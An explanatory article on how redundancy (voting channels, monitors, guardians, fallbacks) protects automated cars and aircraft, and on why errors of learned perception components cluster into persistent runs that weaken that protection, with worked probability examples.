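# How persistent errors in learned components affect the safety of redundant systems

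## What is a redundant system, and how does a learned component go wrong?

A redundant system contains more than one part that can do, or check, the same job. Airliners carry several flight-control computers, and many automated cars carry cameras, radars and lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser pulses). If one part fails, a second can take over or block the wrong command to prevent an accident. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Safety Assessments*, a rule that took effect in September 2024, applies this idea to large passenger aircraft. A failure that would kill many people and usually destroy the aircraft must be so improbable that nobody expects it in the whole service life of all aircraft of the type. It also "must not result from a single failure", a separate requirement that a manufacturer cannot meet by showing that a part very seldom breaks.

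Engineers developed redundancy for relays, valves and circuits, which mostly fail because they wear out or break. Safety-critical systems now also include learned components, which are parts whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data by training, such as a language model or a car's object detector. A learned component can fail without being broken, and its wrong outputs sometimes come singly and sometimes in long unbroken runs. How well redundancy protects the system depends a good deal on which happens, because a long run leaves more time for another part to be wrong as well.

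### Faults, errors, failures and hazards

The standard terms come from computer engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the system stops delivering correct service.

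Suppose a car's obstacle detector was trained on pictures that include no overturned trucks. This gap leaves the detector with a weakness, called a fault, which may lie dormant for years. When the car meets an overturned truck, the detector reports a clear road, and the car's internal list of obstacles omits the truck, which is an error. If nothing corrects the list, the car does not brake, which is the failure. A hazard is a combination of behaviour and surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a car keeping its speed while a truck blocks its lane. If the truck were in a field beside the road, the same fault and error would hurt nobody.

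*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) describes the same chain in the neural networks of automated cars, where a latent weakness produces an error only when the input triggers it, and the error makes the vehicle fail only in some situations.

Whether the wrong report is an error or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. For the detector alone, it is already a failure, since the detector's whole job is to report obstacles. For the car, it is an error, which other parts may still correct. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) points out that machine learning researchers also use "error" in a statistical sense, roughly the distance between the function that training produced and the ideal one. An engineer can infer little about any particular output from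 that distance.

### Channels and how engineers arrange them

A channel is one of several parts, or chains of parts, that can each do or check the same job. In an automated car, a channel may run from a sensor through a detector to a request to brake. A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone makes the whole system fail dangerously. If two channels share a power supply, it is a single point of failure however good the channels are.

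A combined failure occurs when two or more channels are wrong at the same time. If one shared cause produces it, engineers call it a common-cause failure, and the second channel has added no protection. In its December 2022 proposal for the aircraft rule, the FAA counted any set of occurrences that cannot be shown to be independent as a single failure.

The usual defence is diversity: building the channels with different sensors, data, models or teams so that they fail on different inputs. The number of sensors is a poor measure of diversity. Cameras, lidars and radars supply overlapping but not equivalent information, so *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers. For example, a lidar cannot read the colour of a traffic light, so a car with one camera and three lidars has no redundancy for detecting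 red lights.

The simplest arrangement is a vote among equal channels. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind a BMW system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams. It gives a simplified example with a camera, a lidar and a radar channel. Each channel tracks objects on its own and requests an emergency stop when an object comes inside a safety distance. The brakes act if at least two of the three channels request it, so a single channel can't prevent a stop by missing an obstacle or cause one by reporting an obstacle that isn't there. The system still depends on the voter, which Werling and colleagues assume works as specified because it is so simple.

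Other designs use one main channel and a monitor, which judges whether the channel's output is safe to use and can reject it. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such monitors, gives the example of an industrial robot that must not collide with people. Its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects. This monitor is easy to build and check. Monitoring is harder when the safe action depends on what the object is. A car that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down a little for a moving vehicle must distinguish between the two, and a distance reading is not enough to do that. Any monitor for this harder task will miss some wrong outputs. The share of a channel's failures that the system's own checks detect is called the detection coverage.

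When a monitor rejects an output, the system still needs something to act on. Many designs therefore add a fallback, a second channel that takes over when the main channel has no usable output and is usually cruder but easier to analyse. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a main path that merges the outputs of several different learned perception models, and a fallback path with no learned components, which groups lidar points into clusters and applies fixed size limits to them. Designs can also combine these arrangements. Werling and colleagues report that BMW's production system normally follows a comfort channel that draws on all sensors together, but switches to a safe fallback trajectory when the car violates two or more safety constraints, each computed from a single sensor channel.

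All these forms of redundancy can hide failures. As long as a good channel makes up for a bad one, the system behaves normally and the failure may go unnoticed. This is called a latent failure, because the protection is missing without anyone knowing. Avižienis and colleagues warn that a system which silently compensates for errors can conceal a gradual and eventually fatal loss of its redundancy. Under the FAA rule, manufacturers must deal with latent failures that could combine with another failure to cause a hazardous or catastrophic condition. In general, they must eliminate such failures as far as is practical, or else keep the time they stay hidden as short as possible.

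### How a learned component differs from a worn-out relay

A relay is an electrically operated switch. After enough cycles, its contacts burn or stick and it stops switching. A technician can measure the contacts, find the damage and replace the part. A second relay of the same make is a reasonable backup because two relays rarely wear out at the same time. Avižienis and colleagues consider identical channels adequate against physical faults if hardware parts fail independently. For a design fault that the same input triggers every time, they consider identical channels unsuitable and call for separate designs.

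A learned component can be wrong even when no part has broken and every number in its memory is exactly as training left it. *CoDANN II*, a joint study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, describes an aircraft detector that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. The training pictures had included the R66, a helicopter whose rotor rests on a part with much the same triangular shape as a cone. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear.

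Both mistakes arise from how learned components are made. Engineers build a conventional component to a written specification and can check it against that specification. For a learned component, the training examples are the specification, as the National Academies put it, and no set of examples covers every possible input. They conclude that perception systems built this way will never be perfect and that the design of the surrounding system has to allow for this.

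A wrong output also looks like a right one. Many detectors attach a confidence score to each output, but Ferreira and colleagues advise against using the score as it stands, because neural networks can deliver wrong outputs with high confidence. Sometimes no right output exists. Ferreira and colleagues mention a network trained on street scenes with a fixed list of categories that did not include dogs, so it has no correct answer available when a dog crosses the road.

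Finally, a learned component that makes an error will usually make it again on the same input. Once engineers have frozen a trained network, it is for most purposes a fixed function, so the same picture gives the same result. (EASA notes that parallel hardware combined with rounding can make results vary. A language model that picks its words partly by chance varies more.) Trying again often works against software faults that are hard to reproduce, but it achieves little here, and so does running a second copy of the same network on the same picture. Inputs rarely repeat exactly on the road, but successive pictures from a car's camera are nearly alike. The inputs on which a component goes wrong can also lie close together, in a connected part of the space of possible inputs that engineers call a failure region, and the outputs stay wrong for as long as the scene stays inside it.

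### A vehicle with two channels

An isolated error is a wrong output followed immediately by correct ones. A persistent error is a wrong output that recurs over many consecutive outputs. The error duration is the time from the first of these wrong outputs to the next correct one. Whether a duration is long or short depends on the tolerance time, which is how long the system can act on a wrong output before an accident becomes unavoidable.

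Suppose a vehicle has a camera channel and a lidar channel, and brakes if either reports an obstacle. The numbers in this example are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Each channel gives an output every 50 milliseconds and misses an obstacle on 1% of its outputs. The tolerance time is half a second, or ten outputs, during which a vehicle at 60 km/h travels a little over 8 metres. A single miss takes up a tenth of the tolerance time. Ten misses in a row use up all of it, unless the other channel reports the obstacle in the meantime.

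A miss is a failure to report an obstacle that is there, and a false alarm is a report of an obstacle that isn't. Letting either channel trigger the brakes guards well against misses, since the obstacle goes unnoticed only while both channels miss it. But it also causes more false alarms, because a false alarm in either channel can now stop the vehicle. An unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway is dangerous too, and Werling and colleagues set a separate safety requirement against it. Braking only when both channels agree would make false alarms rarer and misses more frequent. Braking when two out of three channels agree is a compromise between these two rules.

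The 1% figure is a probability per output, but safety targets are often set as a rate per hour. Converting one into the other requires knowing how the misses are distributed over time. In an hour with an obstacle constantly in view, a channel produces 72,000 outputs and on average misses the obstacle on 720 of them. If every miss is isolated, there are 720 separate events, each a twentieth of a second long. If the misses come in runs of ten, there are 72 events, each as long as the tolerance time. If they come in runs of 600, there is only about one event every 50 minutes, but the channel misses the obstacle for 30 seconds. A test that only counted wrong outputs would give 1% in all three cases.

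The natural measure depends on how the hazard arises. Werling and colleagues use a probability per encounter for brief situations, such as a slower car cutting in, and a rate per hour for continuous tasks, such as following a truck. Multiplying the probability per encounter by the number of encounters per hour gives the hourly rate. In one of their examples, again with invented numbers, a stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane once in every 50 hours of driving. If the car does not react, it will certainly collide, and one such collision in ten is fatal. To stay below one fatal collision of this kind in a billion hours, the car can fail to react in at most 5 of every 10 million encounters.

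Each encounter spans many outputs, so the two-channel vehicle's 1% miss rate per output does not give the share of encounters in which a channel fails either. If the camera channel's misses are isolated, it can still trigger the brakes in time at practically every encounter. But the same 1% could mean that the camera channel misses the obstacle throughout one encounter in a hundred, and in that encounter only the lidar channel can prevent a collision.

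## How does redundancy stop one wrong output from causing harm?

A vehicle can stay safe despite a wrong output if another channel is right at the same moment, or if the same channel is right again before the tolerance time runs out. Most designs rely on both. The example of the two-channel vehicle, with an output every 50 milliseconds and a 1% miss rate, shows how much protection each gives and under what conditions.

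### Several channels at the same moment

The vehicle brakes if either its camera channel or its lidar channel reports an obstacle, so it fails to brake for an obstacle only when both channels miss it. If each channel misses with probability p, independently of the other, both miss with probability p². When p is 1%, p² is 0.01%, or one output in 10,000.

Braking when either channel reports an obstacle causes more false alarms than relying on one channel. If each channel also independently reports a non-existent obstacle with probability p = 1%, the probability of a false alarm is 2p − p², or 1.99%. Braking only when both channels report an obstacle lowers that probability to 0.01%, but raises the probability of missing a real obstacle to 1.99%.

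Two-out-of-three voting does better than a single channel on both counts. The vote is wrong when at least two channels are wrong. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), because there are three possible pairs, and all three are wrong with probability p³. The sum is 3p² − 2p³, which is about 0.03% when p is 1%.

| Rule for braking | Misses an obstacle | Brakes for nothing |
|---|---|---|
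| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Real channels differ in quality, and engineers can only estimate their failure probabilities from a limited number of tests. Werling and colleagues give an example in which three sensors of different types face 1,000 encounters with pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. A sensor with no recorded misses may still miss a pedestrian later, so they add one to each sensor's failures and two to its trials, which gives estimates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. Two-out-of-three voting then fails in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. Testing only the system as a whole would take about 100,000 faultless encounters to support the same figure, a hundred times as many. The smaller number of tests is enough only if the sensors fail independently. If heavy rain sometimes made two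 of them miss the same pedestrian, 1,000 encounters could easily be too few to reveal it.

Voting can also cope with a late channel. In the same framework, each channel signals for braking at some distance from the obstacle, and the car starts braking at the middle of the three distances. If the channels react at 70, 50 and 5 metres, the car starts braking at 50 metres, as it would if the slowest channel had never reacted.

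Voting also reduces errors only if each channel is wrong less than half the time, because 3p² − 2p³ is smaller than p only when p is below one half. In a scene so difficult that each channel is wrong 70% of the time, the vote is wrong 78% of the time. The same effect appears as hardware ages. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) calculates how long different combinations of sensors and controllers survive. The majority arrangements start out more reliable than a single sensor with a single controller but eventually become less reliable, once enough parts are likely to have broken. Arrangements that need only one of three parts to work survive longest, but the study rules them out because they cannot diagnose their own faults.

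The voter's own failures add to those caused by the channels. If the voter gave a wrong result once in 1,000 decisions, it would cause more than three times as many failures as the channels, which together cause a failure in 0.03% of decisions.

### When two channels disagree

Some systems compare two channels and go to a safe state, such as a controlled stop, when the channels differ. For a simple brake request, this is the same as braking when either channel requests it. Comparison is more useful when an output can take many values, such as the speed limit on a road sign. If each channel independently misreads 1% of signs, both are wrong on only 0.01%, and even then they may give different wrong answers. But they disagree on about 2% of signs, and the system must respond each time.

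*Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) measured this trade-off on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Five variants of two kinds of small neural network misread between 0.39% and 1.6% of the images on their own. Doran and Reif then paired the networks and accepted a digit only if both gave it. One pair, whose networks individually misread 1.6% and 0.42% of the images, gave the same wrong digit on 0.19% and disagreed on 1.58%. In nearly all of the disagreements, one network had read the digit correctly, but comparing the outputs could not show which. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on less than 0.01% of the images, so many of the same digits were evidently hard for both networks.

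Doran and Reif also tried adding two networks' scores for each digit and choosing the digit with the highest total, which always produces an answer. For one pair of networks, this raised the share of correct readings from 99.33% to 99.63%. However, it produced a wrong digit without warning for 0.37% of the images, while the comparison had passed on a wrong digit for only 0.21% and flagged another 0.46% as undecided. A safety engineer may well prefer the comparison despite its lower accuracy, provided the system has something safe to do when the networks disagree.

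That proviso is hard to meet in a car. Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Safety Shell* that a disagreement between two channels doesn't show which of them is wrong, or whether both are. Comparing identical channels would avoid harmless disagreements but miss any weakness the copies share. The channels therefore have to be different, which means they will sometimes disagree when nothing is wrong. For example, one may place a parked van slightly further left than the other, with no effect on the driving. Hanselaar and colleagues surveyed monitor and fallback designs and found that those comparing two complete pictures of the surroundings can catch a problem before it becomes dangerous. But these designs are also highly sensitive to insignificant differences, which can stop the car for no reason. Loosening the threshold for disagreement reduces these stops but lets more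 real errors through.

Designers have looked for milder responses than stopping the car. One design in the survey restricts the car's path to space that both perception channels classify as free. A ghost obstacle in one channel then makes the car drive around an empty spot instead of braking hard, though the car also drives more cautiously in general. *Connected Dependability Cage* uses a voter that discards the outputs of any perception model that deviates strongly from the others, and merges the rest. This works as long as the outlier is wrong, but if most of the models miss the same object, the voter may discard the only correct output.

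### Several outputs over time

Successive outputs from the same channel can provide redundancy without the expense of a second channel. If the camera channel's misses are independent from one output to the next, the probability of ten in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. With an obstacle constantly in view, such a run would occur about once in 160 billion years.

With odds like these, a designer can ignore a few detections to get rid of false alarms. Werling and colleagues mention debouncing, which filters out rapid changes in a sensor's readings. The table below applies three rules to the ten outputs within the tolerance time, again assuming independent errors and miss and false-alarm rates of 1% each.

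| Brake after | Misses the obstacle throughout | Brakes for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Any one report | 10⁻²⁰ | 9.6% |
| Any three reports | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% |
| Three reports in a row | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0008% |

Braking on every report would be intolerable, because almost one in ten half-second periods would contain a false alarm. Requiring three reports in a row nearly eliminates false alarms. But each miss then restarts the count, so three badly timed misses can keep it from reaching three, and the probability of overlooking a real obstacle rises from 10⁻²⁰ to about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

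The rule also adds a delay. The third report comes at least 100 milliseconds after the first, and a vehicle at 60 km/h travels another 1.7 metres in that time. Werling and colleagues give this kind of delay as a reason to expect speed to affect their test results, because a faster car travels farther before the system reacts.

Many systems use a tracker, which keeps a list of objects with their estimated positions and speeds. When a new output arrives, the tracker predicts where each object should be and checks for a detection nearby. If a car ahead is missing from one output, the tracker keeps it on the list and moves it along its expected path, so the rest of the system still receives a position for it. The tracker deletes an object after a set number of misses, because otherwise false detections and cars that have turned off the road would stay on the list forever. This means it also deletes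 a real car if the detector misses it for long enough. The tracker can't help with a truck that the detector has never reported, because the truck was never on the list.

Hanselaar and colleagues propose a car that waits longer before intervening when the danger is less immediate. The car has several channels, each able to continue the journey by itself. At regular intervals, typically between 50 and 200 milliseconds, an arbiter checks each channel's planned path against every channel's picture of the surroundings. It also works out how long the car can continue before only an immediate emergency manoeuvre would avoid the danger. If there is enough time, the arbiter leaves the current channel in charge for another cycle, so a brief false alarm can clear up without any intervention. If the danger persists, the arbiter switches to another channel that has a safe path, or uses the emergency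 manoeuvre if there is none. In the designers' own simulations, this arrangement was at least as safe as the alternatives and interrupted the automated driving less often.

All of this depends on the later outputs being right, and a frozen network's output changes only if its input does. The amount of change needed varies. Doran and Reif took 11 images of the digit 8 that one of their networks had misclassified and rotated them in one-degree steps. The network classified each image correctly at some angle, and it classified 10 of the 11 correctly at about 20 degrees from upright. A modest change of view can therefore correct an error. But the experimenters knew that the digit was an 8, while a car that tried several versions of a picture would have to choose between conflicting answers. Successive pictures from a car's camera also differ by much less than such a rotation, so the probability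 of ten misses in a row is far higher than 10⁻²⁰.

### How designers search for hidden single points of failure

The calculations for several channels are valid only if nothing can make the channels fail together. Engineers check this in two ways. In failure mode and effects analysis, they go through the parts one at a time, ask how each might fail and follow the consequences. They can also start from the accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that would produce it, which gives a fault tree. A single point of failure appears in the tree as a part whose failure alone causes the accident.

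Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, call for this analysis between a learned component and its monitor, covering both common causes and cascading failures, in which one channel makes the other fail. Where learned components are redundant, they recommend at least three, each with checks that detect its own faults and stop its output before it can disturb the others.

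Power supplies and clocks are the most obvious shared parts. If two channels use the same clock and it jumps by a tenth of a second, both may misplace a car approaching at 20 metres per second by 2 metres and still agree with each other. Other shared parts are harder to spot. In the three-channel BMW example, an obstacle triggers braking only if it is in the car's own lane. All three channels depend on one estimate of where the lane is, which comes from a camera, a map and satellite positioning. They also share a speed reading and the brakes. An error in the lane estimate could put a stationary truck outside the lane for all three channels. Werling and colleagues note that the lane estimate has its own redundancy, and they leave its uncertainty out of the example for simplicity.

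Weather can affect two parts of a car at once, even if they share no components. Rain shortens the range of the sensors and makes the road slippery, so the car detects an obstacle later and needs more room to stop. Werling and colleagues warn that treating the two effects as independent can underestimate the risk.

Redundant channels may share their perception. Many cars merge the data from all their sensors into a single world model, the car's internal picture of its surroundings. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) argues that this makes the sensors complementary, not redundant, because the car still has only one picture to act on. Mobileye sells a system built on the opposite principle, but the survey by Hanselaar and colleagues supports its point. In the simplest monitored design, the monitor tests the planned path against the main channel's own world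 model. The monitor can catch a badly planned path, but if the world model omits a pedestrian, a path straight through that pedestrian passes the test.

For learned components, the search must also cover how engineers made them. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, list different kinds of model and different training data as two ways to make such components diverse. Yet their example of a voting ensemble uses several kinds of model trained on the same pedestrian data. If the data contain no pedestrians in wheelchairs, none of the models has been trained on one. Morikawa and Matsubara ask for different data and different development teams as well. Werling and colleagues cite separate training sets to support their assumption that their sensor channels fail independently.

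Networks trained on separate data each learn from fewer examples, which can make them less accurate. Doran and Reif split 60,000 training images between two copies of the same network. One copy classified 99.42% of the test digits correctly and the other 99.56%, compared with 99.58% for a network trained on all the images. Adding the two copies' scores together raised accuracy to 99.57%, so the split made almost no difference on this easy task. It could reduce accuracy much more for objects that are rare even in the full data.

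Labels are the answers marked as correct in the training examples. If the same people or software labelled the data for two channels, both channels learn any consistent mistake in the labels. A test that uses those labels will miss the mistake too, because it will count the wrong answer as right.

### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

Two-out-of-three voting suits a question such as whether to brake. It is much harder to apply to the position of a lane, because three channels may draw three slightly different curves, so that no two match. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a presentation by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, two leaders of the driving-technology company Mobileye, offers a solution. A primary system predicts where the lane is, and a guardian system judges only whether that prediction is valid. If it is, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the prediction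 of a third system, the fallback.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state that if each system fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the whole scheme fails with probability on the order of ε². The car gets a wrong lane if the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, or if the fallback is wrong and the guardian rejects the primary, rightly or wrongly. This happens exactly when at least two of the three systems fail. If each fails independently with probability ε, the probability of a wrong lane is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a two-out-of-three vote.

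A guardian that fails 1% of the time has to catch 99% of the primary's errors, which is a much stricter requirement than it may seem. If it catches only 90% and every other failure rate stays at 1%, the scheme fails about 0.12% of the time instead of 0.03%, mostly because the guardian lets wrong lanes through.

The presentation gives one failure in 1,000 hours as an example of ε. An hourly rate can't be squared like a probability, because the chance that two failures overlap depends on how long each one lasts.

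Mobileye argues that its two subsystems fail independently because they use different sensors. The 2020 article describes one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, each with its own world model and its own fleet of test cars. It compares them to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. Mobileye's website states that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities. That is true if the subsystems fail independently, but the page gives no measurements of how often both miss the same object. Subsystems with different sensors can still fail from a shared cause. For example, the company uses a crowdsourced map, and if both subsystems use it, a wrong entry could cause errors in both at once.

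Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also argue against feeding all sensors into one large network. They describe an artificial problem with three sources of information, each wrong with probability ε. Two are easy to learn from and the third is hard. Separate networks with a majority vote reach an error of the order of ε². A single network trained on all three sources soon reaches an error of ε using the easy ones, then takes a very long time to learn anything from the hard one. This shows that merging sensors early can waste redundancy, but it does not establish that this happens in a real car, because the example has only five input variables and its errors are independent by construction.

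The arrangement is not peculiar to Mobileye. Werling and colleagues remark that the design of BMW's production system strongly resembles it.

### A main channel with a simpler supervisor

*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) argues that duplicating a complex driving system doesn't make it any easier to show that the system is safe. The copies may share a fault, and if they are different, someone has to decide what happens when their outputs conflict. The paper therefore proposes two unequal channels. The nominal channel does all the normal driving, while a supervisor, built from simpler and more predictable methods, monitors it and can bring the car to a safe state. Braking to a halt is not always safe, because a car stopped in a tunnel or in the fast lane of a motorway is itself a hazard.

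The supervisor has two parts. One looks for critical errors in the nominal channel and decides when to take over. The other continuously plans a safe manoeuvre so that a plan is ready when the switch comes. Törngren and colleagues give the supervisor its own highly reliable sensors. It also receives the nominal channel's object list and planned path. This makes checking easier, but a supervisor that relied on that list would miss any object the nominal channel had missed.

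Two sets of rules determine when the supervisor takes over. Internal rules concern the state of the nominal channel, for example whether it reports a fault or whether the car has strayed from the path the channel planned. External rules concern the situation on the road, such as the distance to the car in front, and set a limit on the estimated risk over the next few seconds. If another driver causes the danger, the nominal channel should deal with it first, and the supervisor steps in only if the channel doesn't. The nominal channel can also monitor the supervisor, which sends a regular signal to show that it is working. If the signal stops, the nominal channel brings the car to a safe state. Without such a signal, a failure of the supervisor would remain latent.

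The supervisor can be crude because it only has to reach a safe state. In an example from Salay and Czarnecki, a simple rule takes over from a learned pedestrian detector when the detector reports low confidence. The rule treats every object less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall as a pedestrian. Engineers can check such a rule completely, but a car that always followed it would be very slow in traffic.

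Mobileye's fallback does the same job as the primary system, so the car can continue its journey after the guardian rejects an output. In the design by Törngren and colleagues, a takeover leads to a safety manoeuvre, and they mention handing control back only as a possible extension. A single false alarm from the supervisor could therefore end the trip.

Törngren and colleagues also specify which problems each channel must detect while the car is driving. Both channels must detect broken hardware and design faults, but neither is responsible for detecting common-cause faults, which engineers must prevent during development. It remains open how the channels should divide responsibility for the limits of perception, such as when a healthy detector fails to see an object. They suggest that simpler and more defensive perception in the supervisor might catch some of these errors, but do not expect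 it to catch them all.

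## Why do the errors of learned components last?

Successive images from a car's camera are so similar that if a network misses a truck in one, it will probably miss it in the next. The error lasts until the scene has changed enough for the network to detect the truck, which may take a tenth of a second or the whole encounter.

Software engineers found this pattern in conventional programs long before neural networks reached cars, and their explanation carries over to learned components.

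### Failure regions

A program that reads 20 numbers has an input space of 20 dimensions, in which every possible input is one point. The points that make the program fail tend to lie together. John Knight's *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987), a progress report to NASA, includes a study in which he and Paul Ammann drew some of these failure regions. They used faulty programs that students had written from a single specification. The programs took a list of radar points as input. Ammann and Knight varied two of the input numbers across a grid, held the others fixed and marked every grid point that gave a wrong answer. At the resolution they used, the regions were solid, with no correct answers inside the boundary. The regions varied enormously in size, and of the two they printed, one needed a grid 200,000 times finer than the other.

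Ammann and Knight also tested how easily an input can be moved out of a failure region. They took inputs that had caused a failure, shifted each radar point by 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, and ran the program again. These shifts were small, since the coordinates ranged from −40 to 40. Larger shifts were more likely to produce a correct answer, but at the same shift some faults were much harder to escape than others.

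*The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (Bishop, 1993) examines 30 known defects in two programs that decide when to shut down a nuclear reactor. For each defect, Bishop plotted 15 two-dimensional slices of the input space around a failing input. All 30 defects occupied connected regions of that space, though many of the regions were angular or elongated. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) cites several independent studies with the same result, and adds that failing inputs form blocks and strips more often than scattered points.

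Bishop concedes that his programs were simple and that many of the defects were large ones, which developers had found before release. But he gives a theoretical reason to expect connected regions. A program is a chain of calculations, most of them smooth. If a programmer puts the boundary between two formulas in the wrong place, the program is wrong for a whole range of intermediate values, and the inputs that produce those values usually lie side by side.

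### The path through the input space

When Bishop ran the reactor programs on inputs drawn at random, the times between failures fitted a constant failure rate. He then changed each input from its last value by a small random step, which is closer to how temperatures and pressures behave in a real plant. The overall share of wrong outputs hardly changed, but the chance of failure fell the longer a program had run without one. Inputs that have just left a region that causes failures are still near its edge and can easily move back in. After a long period without failure, they have probably moved further away.

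The effect can be large. In one of Bishop's simulations, the failure region filled 10% of the input space, and each step moved the input by at most 3% of the range. Immediately after the program left the region, the expected number of further successful cycles was over 100. If it survived the first 100, the expected number remaining was over 1,000. With inputs drawn at random, the same fault would cause a failure about once in every ten cycles.

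Bursts of failures last longer when successive inputs are closer together. If the inputs change half as fast, both the bursts and the gaps between them last twice as long, and the average failure rate stays the same. If the steps between inputs are wider than the region where the program fails, it may fail only once or not at all as the inputs cross that region.

Suppose a car's detector fails on a certain white van whenever the van is between 20 and 30 metres away. A car approaching the parked van at 60 km/h crosses this zone in 0.6 seconds and, at 20 outputs a second, gets 12 wrong outputs. At 30 km/h it takes 1.2 seconds and gets 24. Doubling the camera's speed would also produce 24 wrong outputs at 60 km/h, but the error would still last 0.6 seconds, so the extra pictures add very little protection. If the car follows the same van through traffic at a steady 25 metres, the van stays in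 the zone and the error can last for minutes. Restarting the software would not help, as Bishop notes of conventional programs, because the restarted program receives much the same input.

### Isolated flaws and thinly trained regions

Most neural networks are continuous functions, so if a network scores a truck well below the threshold for reporting it, the score will also be below the threshold for every sufficiently similar picture. But two successive frames may not be similar enough, so continuity alone does not make an error last.

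The aviation study *CoDANN II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of error. The first comes from an isolated discontinuity in the network, and changing a single pixel might be enough to correct it. The next frame is then no more likely to be wrong than any other. The second occurs when the input lies in a region where the network had little training data or where the task is intrinsically harder, and an error on one frame then makes an error on the next more likely.

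*Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) deals with isolated errors. It defines a momentary miss as a frame in which the detector's score for an object drops sharply, though it is high in the frames immediately before and after. A simple filter removes such a miss.

A lasting error can defeat a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy readings over time. The filter normally relies on successive readings having uncorrelated errors, so that averaging ten readings cancels out much of the noise. If all ten readings place a car 2 metres too far to the left, the average does too, and the filter's confidence in the estimate rises because the readings agree. Cima and colleagues warn that regions with little training data violate the filter's assumptions and produce "sequences of heightened errors".

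More training data can shrink some of these regions. A detector that was never trained on overturned trucks can learn to detect them from pictures. Other regions have causes outside the network. Cima and colleagues show a 12-megapixel picture in which a helicopter occupies a single pixel. One pixel holds too little information for any detector to do well, and a distant helicopter may stay that small for many frames.

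A change in the environment can keep a component's error rate high for much longer. Dirt on a lens degrades every picture until someone cleans the lens, and snow may cover the lane markings for a whole journey. If a city introduces a new type of vehicle after engineers have frozen the network, the network may misread that vehicle every time until they retrain it. The detector's average accuracy over all inputs may still be high, so Cima and colleagues want developers to also check the average error on subsets of the operating conditions.

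### A two-state model of lasting errors

In the 1990s, researchers in Pisa and London put these ideas into probability models for control software, which reads its inputs, calculates and acts in a loop. In *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software*, Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues made two changes to the usual models. They defined system failure over several successive cycles, because the controlled system can usually tolerate a short burst of errors. They also allowed for correlation between cycles, which they expected because physical inputs move along a path.

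In *Dependability models for iterative software considering correlation between successive inputs* (1995), Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico call the assumption of independent cycles "often false". They also include the possibility that several failures, none fatal alone, together end a mission. Their later model, in *Modelling the effects of input correlation in iterative software* (1997), uses quantities that developers can usually obtain by testing.

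The simplest model of this kind is a two-state Markov chain, in which the component is either right or wrong and the probability of its next state depends only on its current state. Let p be the overall share of wrong outputs and q the probability that a wrong output is followed by another wrong one. Over a long period, the component must enter the wrong state as often as it leaves. The probability that a right output is followed by a wrong one is therefore p(1 − q)/(1 − p).

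A run of wrong outputs lasts at least n outputs with probability qⁿ⁻¹, and its average length is 1/(1 − q). If a channel produces N outputs an hour, an average of Np(1 − q) runs start each hour. The table applies these formulas to a channel that produces 72,000 outputs an hour and misses an obstacle, which is constantly in view, in 1% of them.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Runs per hour | Average duration | Runs of ten or more per hour |
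|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 713 | 0.05 s | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 50% | 360 | 0.1 s | 0.7 |
| 80% | 144 | 0.25 s | 19 |
| 90% | 72 | 0.5 s | 28 |
| 95% | 36 | 1 s | 23 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 5 s | 6.6 |

The channel has the same accuracy in every row. If a miss follows a miss with probability 0.95, runs of ten or more misses begin about 23 times an hour and contain 91% of all misses. Even a probability of 0.5 makes long runs about 10¹⁵ times as frequent as they would be if misses were independent. Above 0.9, long runs become less frequent, but only because the misses are concentrated in fewer, longer runs.

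Clustering also lengthens the periods without errors. With independent misses, the channel gets through 100 outputs, or five seconds, without a miss 37% of the time. At q = 0.95, it does so 94% of the time. A short test drive is therefore likely to make the clustered channel look better, although it is far more dangerous in a vehicle that can tolerate single misses but not ten in a row.

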